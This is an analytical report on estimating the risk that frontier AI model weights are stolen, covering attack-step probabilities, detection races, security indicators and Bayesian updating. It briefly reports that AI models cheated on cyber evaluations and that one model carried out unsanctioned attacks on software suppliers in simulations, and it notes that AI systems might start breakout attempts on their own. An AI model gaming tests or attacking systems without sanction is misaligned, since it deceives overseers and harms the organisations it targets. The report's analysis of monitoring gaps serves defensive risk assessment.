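In the baseline, the group has a 70% chance of gaining higher privileges, a 65% chance of moving from the first machine to others, and an 80% chance of carrying out the final encryption, which gives about a 36% chance of completing all three. The model has nine steps between the first entry and the encryption, and Murray and colleagues put the chance of technical success at about 10%. If that figure covers all nine steps, the chance of completing the other six is a little over a quarter. That is an average of about 80% per step, so the attack can fail nine times out of ten without any step being very hard.

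A weight thief would not need to encrypt anything, and removing that step raises the 10% estimate to 12.5%. Even with that change, the estimate applies poorly to an AI developer, because the victims in the model are medium-sized firms with basic defences, and the ransomware group can attack any firm that has a flaw it can exploit, while a weight thief has only a handful of targets. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers even for ransomware. The 10% is still useful for illustrating how the calculation works.

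The chance of success also changes as an attack goes on. To estimate the criminals' workload, Murray and colleagues assumed that half of all attacks fail after about a day of work, a quarter fail after five days, and the remaining quarter take ten days and may succeed. If 10% of all attacks succeed, 40% of those in the last group do. A developer that discovers an intruder at this late stage should use a figure near 40%.

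### What counts as an attempt

The probability that an attempt succeeds depends on what the assessor counts as an attempt. Murray and colleagues start counting when the group launches an attack on a particular device with a known flaw. They also cite a count of 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. By their rough division, each ransomware criminal would make 160,000 attempts a year and succeed a handful of times. They suspect that such counts include every phishing email or automated scan. For the same criminals and break-ins, the success probability would be 10% under the first definition and perhaps one in 40,000 under the second.

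A developer could easily combine two definitions of an attempt by accident. If its firewall logged 10,000 "attempts" in a year and it applied the 10% success rate from a study like this one, it would expect 1,000 successful attacks. Attempt frequency and success probability have to use the same definition, and for attacks on weights the most useful one is probably a serious, targeted operation.

In the ransomware model, the estimated number of attempts depends partly on the assumed probability of success. Murray and colleagues settled on 200 attempts per group per year after comparing three figures: 150 from the group's working capacity, 350 from reported successes, and 400 from how often a group needs a payment to stay motivated. The last two figures assume that 10% of attempts succeed, and both would have doubled if the assumption had been 5%.

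A mistake in the success probability does little harm to a ransomware estimate, because reports of successful attacks limit the product of the attempt rate and the success probability. There are no known thefts of weights to check that product against, so a mistake in the success probability changes the estimated rate of theft by the same proportion.

### When attempts and steps share a weakness

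If ten attempts each have a 10% chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Independence is a reasonable assumption for a ransomware group that attacks ten different firms, but much less so for ten attempts on the same AI developer, because they all face the same defences.

Suppose that one developer in five has a serious weakness, that every attempt on such a developer has a 50% chance of success, and that attempts on other developers always fail. An assessor who cannot tell whether a developer has the weakness should give a single attempt a 0.2 × 50% = 10% chance of success. But the chance of at least one success in ten attempts on that developer is only about 20%, because four developers in five don't have the weakness. The expected number of successes in ten attempts is 1, the same as if each attempt had an independent 10%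 chance. If every theft costs the same, the expected annual loss is therefore the same too. With a shared weakness, though, the successes are concentrated on fewer developers, and a second theft of the same model does little extra damage.

The target's weaknesses may matter more than the attacker's luck. Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate security experts. In the simulated answers, failures to move between machines were mainly due to how the target had divided its network, not to a lack of skill. This is weak evidence because it comes from models, but if the finding is right, attempts on the same network will tend to succeed or fail together. Attackers can also learn from a failed attempt, and so can the developer if it notices the attempt.

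Steps can also share a weakness, but this raises the chance that the attack succeeds. Multiplying 70% for gaining privileges by 65% for moving between machines gives 46%, which is correct if the 65% applies to intruders who have already gained the privileges. If it applies to all intruders, and the same careless handling of passwords allows both steps, then anyone who can manage the harder step can also manage the easier one. The chance of completing both is then 65%, and the chance for the whole attack rises from 10% to about 14%.

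| Assumption | One attempt succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All steps and attempts independent | 10% | 65% |
| Attempts share a weakness that one developer in five has | 10% | 20% |
| Two steps share a weakness, attempts independent | 14% | 79% |

An assessor who ignores these links will tend to underestimate the chance that a single attempt succeeds and overestimate how much repeated attempts add to the overall chance. The two errors may partly cancel, but an assessor can't rely on that. Murray and colleagues tried to limit the problem by leaving out steps that overlapped with others. For example, they have no separate step for stealing passwords because the step for gaining privileges already covers something similar.

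### The race between copying and detection

A thief who reaches the weights still has to get the copy out of the developer's network. RAND assumed that the size of frontier models makes this easier to notice or block, and a simple formula shows how much that could be worth. If the developer has the same chance every day of noticing the transfer and stopping it, then

success probability = (1 − daily detection probability)^(days needed)

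If a thief has a 2% chance of being detected each day, a theft that takes 100 days succeeds about 13% of the time (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13), while one that takes 10 days succeeds about 82% of the time. Research from 2026 found that thieves may need much less time than defenders have assumed.

| Days needed | Success probability at 2% detection per day | Daily detection probability that would hold success to 10% |
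|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 2% |
| 30 | 55% | 7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 1 | 98% | 90% |

The right-hand column is more useful to a security team. If monitoring is adequate against a 100-day transfer, its daily chance of detection must be about nine times as high to be adequate against a 10-day transfer. If the transfer takes one day, the developer must be almost certain to detect it that day.

Detecting a transfer prevents theft only if staff also stop it before it finishes. If they take three days to act on an alarm, the alarm must come in the first 97 days of a 100-day transfer, so the delay barely changes the thief's chance of success. For a 10-day transfer, the alarm must come in the first seven days, and the thief's chance rises from 82% to 87%. With the same delay, a transfer of three days or less would always succeed.

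The formula treats each day as a new, independent chance of detection, which can overstate the defender's chance of catching the thief. A monitoring system may not cover the thief's route at all, and then more time does not help. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the system cannot detect the transfer and a 50% chance that it has a 4% daily chance of detecting it. The average chance of detection on the first day is still 2%, but the thief's chance of completing a 100-day transfer is 51%, compared with 13% if the daily chance were always 2%. For a 10-day transfer, the difference is small (83% compared with 82%). A developer that relies on copying being slow therefore depends heavily on its monitoring having no gaps.

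There seem to be no published measurements of the daily chance of detecting weight theft. The nearest guide is RAND's point that most advanced persistent threats go unnoticed for years. If at least half go unnoticed for more than a year, the daily chance of detection cannot average more than about 0.2%, and a thief facing that chance would complete a 100-day transfer 83% of the time. This is probably too pessimistic for weights, since an intruder who lies low is harder to notice than one who moves terabytes. That difference suggests that the developer should use separate daily figures for the two activities.

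Murray and colleagues cite the security company Secureworks, which found that the average time ransomware groups spent inside a network fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023. Secureworks thought the groups were hurrying because defenders had become better at spotting them. Better detection may thus make attackers faster, and a developer that assumes they will still take as long to copy the weights will overestimate how much the better detection helps.

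The chance that the whole theft succeeds is the chance of reaching the weights multiplied by the chance of completing the copy. If a state operation has a 30% chance of reaching the weights and a 2% chance of being detected each day while copying them, the theft succeeds 4% of the time with a 100-day transfer and 25% of the time with a 10-day one. In a chain of steps, the race formula should replace the copying step rather than being added as another step. The ransomware model, for instance, has no separate step for avoiding detection because its other steps already account for it.

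Interrupting long transfers does not help protect the techniques used to build models. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, some of these techniques fit into a few lines of code or a brief conversation.

### The SL3 ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not independently verify the report.

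Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI disputes the rating in the replies that the Greek news site Protothema summarises. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment, and that government and industry had to cooperate to protect the most powerful models as a matter of national security. OpenAI said that model security was one of its main priorities and that it used several layers of protection, including AI tools. According to ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Anthropic spokesperson also said that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work. The article notes that there is no evidence of an actual theft by Chinese hackers.

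Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026). According to the same article, Anthropic had acknowledged in an August risk report that its defences were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level. The admission about insiders fits a rating just below SL3, since a system at SL3 should be able to stop insiders as well as criminal syndicates.

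The rating implies a low chance of success for amateurs and individual professionals (OC1 and OC2), because SL3 includes the defences of the levels below it. Criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) would probably fail against a developer that is fully at SL3, but RAND's definitions don't imply the same for a developer just below that level. They also don't imply that SL3 defences would stop leading state groups (OC4), let alone the top state operations (OC5). A system is likely to stop the standard operations of OC4 groups only at SL4.

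Turning this into numbers is mostly guesswork, because "likely" isn't defined as a percentage. If it means that 95% of OC3 attempts fail, the chance of at least one theft from five independent attempts in a year is 23%. If it means 80%, the chance is 67%. Both readings are fair, and a developer could truthfully claim SL3 under either.

The way RAND built the levels adds to the doubt. When RAND assigned security measures to each level, it treated any attack method with a feasibility score of 1 as infeasible for that class of attacker, but a score of 1 can mean an almost 20% chance of success. The experts then adjusted the lists of measures, which may have closed such gaps, but RAND did not design the lists to keep the probability of success below a stated figure.

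A single rating for a whole company also hides differences within it. RAND distinguishes five environments where weights need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service, and copies that other organisations run themselves. If one environment is much weaker than the others, a capable thief will look for the weights there. The news accounts omit who the assessors were and which environments they examined. RAND says that judging whether a real system meets its requirements is challenging and even controversial.

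The missing numbers matter most when the attacker is a state. Suppose a leading cyber power aims two OC4 operations at a developer around SL3 in one year, and each has the same chance of success, somewhere between 20% and 60%. If the operations are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is between 36% and 84%. These inputs are invented, but an SL3 rating is compatible with all of them. The absence of known thefts is too, if only one in twenty state thefts becomes public, as in the earlier example.

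## Security indicators that can be monitored

Assessors judge only occasionally whether a developer meets SL3, and an SL3 rating leaves the probability of theft by a state very uncertain. A developer's security team can also monitor signals that change from day to day, such as how many people can read the weights or how quickly engineers fix known flaws. Each signal should raise or lower a particular term in the calculation of the probability of theft.

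### Risk indicators and control indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator is a measurable proxy for the size of a risk, such as a model's score on a test of hacking skill. A key control indicator is a measurable proxy for how well a safeguard works, such as the share of attacks that a containment measure stops.

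Each risk indicator has a threshold that is paired with a control threshold. If the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the developer must meet the control threshold, and must pause development if it can't. The pairing depends on the developer's risk tolerance, the level of risk it has committed not to exceed. Any two of the risk threshold, control threshold and risk tolerance determine the third. In a fictional example, Campos and colleagues suppose that a developer whose model scores 60% on Cybench, a hacking test, needs SL3 to keep the risk of major economic damage, which they set at $500 million, below 1% a year.

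The same logic applies to theft. Suppose a developer will accept a 5% annual probability of theft, which corresponds to about 0.051 successful thefts a year. If its risk indicators suggest one serious attempt a year, its defences must keep the probability that an attempt succeeds to about 5% or less. If the indicators suggest four attempts a year, the limit falls to 0.051 / 4, or about 1.3%.

The last step is the weak point, because somebody has to show that a given set of defences holds the success probability to 1.3%. Campos and colleagues concede that current methods can't rigorously show that control thresholds keep risk below the tolerance. They would prefer continuous measurements of how well weights are protected, but they accept security levels if outside auditors confirm them. Relying on security levels brings back the problem that RAND never defined "likely" as a percentage.

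Campos and colleagues suggest making an indicator's meaning clearer with a Delphi survey, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and revise them after seeing the group's answers. The survey could identify which hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. A test built from those tasks would provide some information about real attacks, limited by what the experts know.

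Indicators also differ in when they change. A leading indicator, such as the number of unpatched systems, changes before a theft and leaves time to act, but most changes in it are not followed by a theft. A lagging indicator, such as the time a company took to discover past intruders, records events that have already happened. There are hardly any such events involving model weights, so developers have to rely mostly on leading indicators, which nobody can check against a record of thefts.

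### Four families of signals

Threat signals describe the attackers, exposure signals describe the routes to the weights, control signals describe the strength of the defences, and detection signals describe the traces that intruders leave. In the table, a red team is a group that the developer pays to attack its systems. Multiparty authorisation means that at least two people must approve an action, such as copying the weights. A honeypot is a decoy file or machine that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch.

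| Family | Signal | What it measures | Term it should move | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Intelligence warnings | Plans or interest of a particular group | Attempt frequency | Governments can only warn of operations they have noticed, and may keep those secret |
| Threat | Targeted phishing of staff | Efforts to obtain employees' passwords | Attempt frequency | One campaign can produce hundreds of messages, and trained staff report more of them |
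| Threat | Growth in AI cyber capability | Which attacks software can carry out, and at what cost | Mainly success probability | Tests leave out motive and often defenders |
| Exposure | People, services and copies with access | Number of routes to the weights | Success probability, and attempt frequency for insiders | A count gives a forgotten copy the same weight as a well-guarded one |
| Exposure | Unpatched systems | Known flaws open to an intruder | Success probability | The count omits unknown flaws and machines missing from the inventory |
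| Control | Red-team results | Whether skilled attackers can reach the weights | Success probability | Results depend on the team's skill, time and permitted methods |
| Control | Time to revoke access | How long a stolen account stays usable | Success probability | An average hides the slowest cases |
| Control | Coverage of multiparty authorisation | Share of routes on which one person cannot act alone | Success probability, especially for insiders | The uncovered share may include the easiest route |
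| Detection | Unusual outbound traffic | Possible copying in progress | Probability that a theft is happening now | Legitimate transfers are large too, and slow copying can look normal |
| Detection | Honeypot contacts | Somebody exploring the network | Attempt frequency | Careful intruders avoid decoys, and curious staff open them |
| Detection | Time to discovery | How long past intruders went unnoticed | Success probability | The figure covers only intruders whom somebody found |

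The number of people with access affects two terms because each person could steal the weights or have their access stolen. Suppose that each person with read access has a 0.02% chance per year of stealing the weights. With 1,000 such people, the annual probability of insider theft is 18%, and with 50 it is 1%. The 0.02% figure is invented, and one disgruntled researcher can pose more risk than hundreds of contented ones. RAND pointed out that most staff don't need read access to the whole file, so the number of people with access is one of the easier indicators to reduce.

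How often a team measures an indicator can matter as much as which indicator it measures. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A developer that counts its unpatched systems every Monday could record zero each time even if every flaw had stayed open from Tuesday to Friday.

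Red-team results come closest to measuring success probability directly, but a developer can't afford many exercises. If a red team attacks five times and always fails, the 95% upper bound on its success probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. That bound applies only to attackers like the red team, so five failures by ten professionals working for a month are weak evidence that an intelligence service with a thousand specialists would fail.

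For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. The participants ranked common specifications for top-tier red-teaming second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells such exercises, and the paper discloses that Irregular could profit from the recommendation. The recommendation still makes sense, because a pass at one developer can't be compared with a pass at another without a common specification.

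Detection signals serve as both risk indicators and control indicators. A honeypot contact suggests that an intruder is present, while the average time to discovery shows how well monitoring has worked. How much a single contact should raise the estimate depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often such contacts occur during an attack than at other times. These signals are chosen to detect copying, and detecting altered weights requires separate integrity checks.

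### AI cyber capability in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published the clearest example of a threat signal that moves within months. AISI gives models hacking tasks and estimates a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

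The horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, in a year if it doubles every eight months, and by a factor of about 5.9 if it doubles every 4.7 months. An assessor's forecast for the end of 2026 would therefore have doubled in three months. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

By May the tasks were too easy to measure the best models. The longest task would take an expert about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. AISI had also begun to use cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that requires a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. A newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range in 3 of 10.

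The latest results date from 1 December 2026. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The models started without login credentials and had to gain administrative control of the research part of the network, which is roughly what a thief looking for weights would want. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

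GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy cyber range took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, whose title refers to the fastest run, reports that AISI spent five months building the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. The success rate rose from zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, to 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, released about four months later in mid-November.

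Other tests also show improvement, though not always by as much. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and that neither model solved any challenge in the top category. These challenges use real software and hardware, so they may be a better guide than a single simulated network.

### Why test results are not attack frequency

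A capability test mainly helps estimate an attack's chance of success, and usually covers only some of the steps. Suppose an assessor gives a group of attackers a 30% chance of getting into a developer's network, a 40% chance of then gaining control of the research systems, and a 50% chance of then copying the weights unnoticed. The whole theft succeeds 6% of the time. If AI raises the chance of gaining control to 80%, the theft succeeds 12% of the time. Zero Energy is evidence about that second step, but it is not direct evidence of how many groups will try.

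Even for that step, the conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. Help Net Security reported that the range had automated protection on its machines but no security staff to respond. It also reported that a router error let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. All 23 successful runs took place on the same network, so they may have depended on the same weaknesses. The NCSC warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team.

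The tests can also understate what attackers could do, because testers choose the token budget and models do better with a larger one. In a study by Lyptus Research, GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget rose from two million to ten million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Cheating has the opposite effect, because a model that finds a shortcut can score higher than its hacking skill warrants. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

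Attackers also need a capable model without safeguards. They could defeat the safeguards on a public service or wait for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. AISI found that recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months in 2025. If that gap held, open-weight models would match the September 2026 model GPT-6 Astra between about January and April 2027. AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the most recent jumps in capability. The NCSC expects them to reach this capability during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

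Lower costs could well increase the number of attempts. At $168 for a median run, the $10,000 budget that marks RAND's OC2 class would pay for about 60 runs. But the number of attempts also depends on whether attackers want the weights, and evidence of that has to come from real attacks. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British ministry. These suggest that attackers are adopting AI, though they don't show how many are interested in AI developers.

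AI systems that attack on their own initiative are a partial exception, because testers can measure how often they do. In September AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models. If the simulations resemble a developer's real systems, the developer could use such a rate as a starting point for estimating how often its own models might try to break out.

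The control thresholds should also change as capability rises. If a developer takes 24 hours to revoke a compromised account, an attacker as fast as GPT-6.2 Astra in its median run would gain control of the research systems more than eight hours before the account closed. The NCSC thinks such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time. It also advises organisations to treat any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

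### Ambiguous alerts, gamed targets and silent attackers

A rise in alerts can mean more attacks or better sensors. Suppose intruders make 50 attempts a year and a developer's sensors detect 40% of them, which gives 20 alerts. The developer then installs sensors that detect 80%, and the next year another 50 attempts give 40 alerts. The threat would appear to have doubled on a chart of alerts, although the developer was safer.

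Dividing the number of alerts by the share of attempts that the sensors detect gives 50 attempts in both years. A red team can estimate that share by making a known number of attempts and counting how many trigger an alert. The correction works only for intruders who behave like the red team. A fall in alerts is equally ambiguous, because it can mean either fewer attempts or a broken sensor.

Once managers set a target for an indicator, staff have a reason to improve the number in the easiest way. A team told to reduce the number of accounts with access to the weights could move ten engineers onto one shared account. The count would fall by nine, but all ten could still reach the weights, and nobody could tell from the logs which of them had copied something. A developer could also improve its red-team results by hiring a weaker team or by forbidding the team to use bribery and break-ins.

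In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for auditors to choose their own measures instead of only checking those a company has selected, and for the audit criteria to be protected against gaming. They also warn that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Surprise checks would probably help with both gaming and outdated findings, because staff can't prepare for a measurement they don't expect.

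The most serious fault is that the most capable attackers produce the fewest signals. The earlier example had 20 OC2 attempts a year, each with a 0.1% chance of success, and 2 OC4 attempts, each with a 9% chance. Suppose sensors detect half of the OC2 attempts but only one in twenty of the OC4 attempts.

| Change in attempts | Expected detections per year | Annual probability of theft |
|---|---|---|
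| None | 10.1 | 18% |
| OC2 attempts double | 20.1 | 20% |
| OC4 attempts double | 10.2 | 32% |

A security team that watched only total detections would react strongly to the change that hardly affects the risk and miss the one that nearly doubles it. Counting each class separately would help a little, but because only one OC4 detection is expected every ten years, the OC4 count would usually be zero in either case.

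Governments can sometimes learn of these operations by spying on the people who run them. Gekker and colleagues recommend that governments share classified threat intelligence with AI developers, and their participants ranked better sharing of information about threats and incidents as the second most important priority. These warnings are therefore valuable even when there are few of them, but the absence of a warning is weak evidence of safety.

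### What developers publish

Developers mostly publish figures on what their models can do and how well they refuse harmful requests. For example, OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in the company's tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a control indicator in Campos and colleagues' sense, but it measures protection against misuse by customers, not how hard the weights are to steal. A thief who had the weights could retrain the model to stop refusing.

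Most public information about how developers protect weights comes from general statements, like those OpenAI and Anthropic made when the press reported their SL3 ratings. No developer seems to publish how many people or services can read its weights, how much of that access needs a second person's approval, how long it takes to revoke access, or how long past intruders went unnoticed. AISI has tested frontier companies' internal monitoring systems and published early lessons in July 2026, but this is far from a regular series of figures.

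Some of this secrecy is justified, because a thief could use details such as how long a stolen account stays open or which route to the weights needs only one person's approval. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, and propose that independent auditors see them and publish a summary. They define four levels of assurance for such audits and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the developer only at the highest level, so for now readers of the summary must place some trust in the developer as well as the auditor.

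Even if the figures were published, no one could judge whether they were good enough without a threshold to compare them with, and that threshold depends on a risk tolerance. Campos and colleagues found in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of the kind they describe.

Outsiders receive new figures on AI cyber capability every few months but almost none on the defences of particular developers. This imbalance can bias their estimates of the probability of theft. If they update on everything they see, their estimates will tend to rise even in years when the defences keep pace.

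## Turning indicators into a probability

A security team with a new alarm, or an outsider with a new test result, can use Bayes' rule to update an estimate of the probability of an attack. The arithmetic is short, but it is hard to find out how often a signal appears with and without an attack. For ordinary break-ins, statisticians can learn this from the records of many firms. No such records exist for theft of weights, so an assessor has to rely on red teams and expert judgement, and needs some way to check the experts.

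### Updating the odds

Bayes' rule is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that in any given month there is a 2% chance that a thief is copying the weights. An alarm for unusual outbound traffic goes off in 90% of months with a theft and in 10% of months without one. Then

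old odds = 0.02 / 0.98 ≈ 0.020

likelihood ratio = 0.90 / 0.10 = 9

new odds ≈ 0.18

new probability = 0.18 / 1.18 ≈ 16%

When an alarm that catches 90% of thefts goes off, the chance that a theft has occurred can be far below 90%, because false alarms can outnumber real ones. If 20 out of 1,000 months have a theft, the alarm goes off in 18 of them. If it also goes off in 98 of the 980 months without a theft, only 18 of the 116 alarms are real, which is about 16%.

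The starting probability matters as much as the alarm. If it is 0.2% instead of 2%, the same alarm raises it to only 1.8%, and if it is 10%, the alarm raises it to 50%. The starting probability also has to cover the same period as the alarm's error rates. Applying this monthly alarm to an annual probability of 18% would give 66%, which is far too high.

The table shows how the result depends on the two error rates.

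| Alarm goes off during a theft | Alarm goes off in a quiet month | Likelihood ratio | Probability of theft after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 | 16% |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 9% |
| 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 8% |
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 65% |

Developers have no thefts to measure the first column from, so they have to estimate it from red-team exercises. They can measure the second column fairly well from ordinary operations, as long as almost none of the months they count as quiet had an undetected thief. Reducing false alarms can also raise the probability of theft after an alarm more than improving detection does. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would only lift that probability from 16% to 17%, while cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% lifts it to 65%.

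A month without an alarm is also evidence. The likelihood ratio of silence is 0.10 / 0.90, or one ninth, which lowers the probability of theft from 2% to about 0.2%. But a careful state operation might trigger the alarm only 5% of the time, on top of the usual 10% chance of a false alarm. The alarm would then stay silent in about 86% of months with a theft and 90% of months without one, so silence would lower the probability only from 2% to 1.9%.

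### When two signals overlap

Suppose the developer has a second alarm, for unusually heavy reading of the weight files, with the same error rates, and both alarms go off in the same month. If they are independent, the odds of theft rise by another factor of 9, and the probability goes from 16% to 62%.

The two alarms are probably not independent. When engineers move a new model to another data centre, they read the whole file and send it over the network, which can trigger both. The correct likelihood ratio for the second alarm compares how often it follows the first during a theft with how often it does so in quiet months. If those rates are 90% and 60%, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5, and the second alarm raises the probability of theft only from 16% to 22%.

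The error from treating related alarms as independent grows quickly with the number of alarms. Treating five alarms with a ratio of 9 each as independent would give a 99.9% probability of theft, even if one routine transfer had triggered all five. A developer can reduce this error by checking its logs for alarms that tend to go off together in harmless months.

Some indicators, such as red-team results, change slowly and bear on how well the defences would hold rather than on whether a theft is happening now. Suppose an assessor puts the probability that an attempted theft succeeds at 5%, with as much confidence as if she had watched 20 attempts and seen one succeed. If a red team then fails in all of five attempts, her estimate falls to 1/25, or 4%. If it succeeds in one of the five, her estimate rises to 2/25, or 8%. With an average of four theft attempts a year, the annual probability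 of theft falls from 18% to 15% in the first case and rises to 27% in the second.

She may also think a red-team attempt is only a fifth as informative as an attempt by a real intelligence service. Five failures then count as one, and her estimate falls only to 1/21, or 4.8%. The one-fifth weight is a judgement, but writing it down lets a colleague disagree with it.

### Weights learned from many firms

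A statistician with records on thousands of firms, some of which suffered breaches, can learn from the differences between them how much each indicator matters. Logistic regression, a standard method, fits the formula

log odds of a breach = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is an indicator, such as slow patching, and each b is the weight the method learns for it (unrelated to model weights). Adding to the log-odds multiplies the odds, so the formula works much like the odds form of Bayes' rule. A weight of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds, because e^0.7 ≈ 2. The method estimates all the weights together, so two indicators that mostly repeat each other split their shared effect instead of each being counted in full.

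A hazard model estimates the rate of breaches instead:

rate = baseline rate × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

A survival model uses the timing of each breach and the length of time that unbreached firms have been observed. Suppose the baseline rate is 0.02 breaches a year, slow patching doubles it, and an exposed remote-access service triples it. If these effects multiply, a firm with both problems has a rate of 0.12 breaches a year, which gives it about an 11% probability of at least one breach in a year.

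*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues) tried to forecast incidents like those in Verizon's annual breach reports from 258 features of organisations' networks, all measurable from outside without the organisations' cooperation. *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents* (Liu, 2019) notes that by the time a firm detects a breach, it may be too late. It compares detection to a biopsy on a patient who may already be ill, and prediction to estimating whether a healthy person will fall ill.

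A forecast of this kind is more useful to someone who deals with many firms than to any one of them. Suppose 200 of 10,000 firms will have a breach in the next year, and a model flags 90% of those firms and 10% of the others. The flagged firms have a 16% risk of a breach, and the rest about 0.2%. An insurer could set its prices by that difference and do well on average, but a single flagged firm would still have an 84% chance of getting through the year without a breach.

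The first obstacle for AI developers is that no theft of frontier weights has been publicly confirmed. A common rule of thumb is to have about ten events for each coefficient in a regression, so a plain regression on 258 indicators would need about 2,600 breaches.

Indicator weights taken from a model of ordinary breaches may be wrong for this purpose. Many criminals look for any firm with an open flaw, so a visibly careless firm suffers more breaches than a careful one. But an intelligence service that wants a particular model will attack its developer however careful the developer is. To use invented numbers, good patching might cut the annual chance of a criminal breach from 3% to 1%, but cut the chance that a state operation succeeds only from 30% to 27%. A breach model trained on criminal attacks would then greatly overstate how much patching protects against state operations.

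The leading developers probably resemble one another more than a random sample of firms does, so outside signals are less useful for telling them apart. Outsiders also can't see the features that matter most for weights, such as how many people can read the file. Models of ordinary breaches are still a reasonable source for estimating the risk from criminals, but they help little in estimating the risk from states.

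### SaferAI's six steps

If records don't show how an indicator relates to a probability, an assessor can ask experts to estimate the relationship. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, describes the most detailed published procedure for this, which has six steps. Murray and colleagues applied the method in a companion study, which produced the ransomware estimates discussed earlier.

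SaferAI built the method to estimate how much AI adds to the harm from attacks on other targets. The table lists what each step would need if someone adapted the method to weight theft.

| Step | SaferAI's version, for attacks aided by AI | What theft of weights would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combine types of attacker, target and method, and keep a representative set | Each class of attacker, plus insiders and AI systems, against each place that holds a copy |
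| 2. Split each scenario into factors | Number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, chance of success at each step, damage | The same, with steps for finding the weights and copying them before anyone intervenes |
| 3. Estimate a baseline | Each factor for attackers with little or no help from AI | Each factor for a developer with a stated set of defences |
| 4. Choose indicators | A test of AI ability for each factor | Exposure, control and threat signals as well as tests of AI |
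| 5. Map indicators to factors | Ask experts for each factor's value at several levels of AI ability | Ask for each factor's value at several levels of each signal |
| 6. Combine the estimates | Monte Carlo simulation | The same, plus a way to update when an alarm goes off |

The first step excludes most possible scenarios. SaferAI's example lists of attackers, targets and methods give 560 combinations, and the companion study models nine. The selection favours attacks that have been common. That may be acceptable for ransomware, but for model weights it would tend to leave out attacks that AI systems start on their own initiative.

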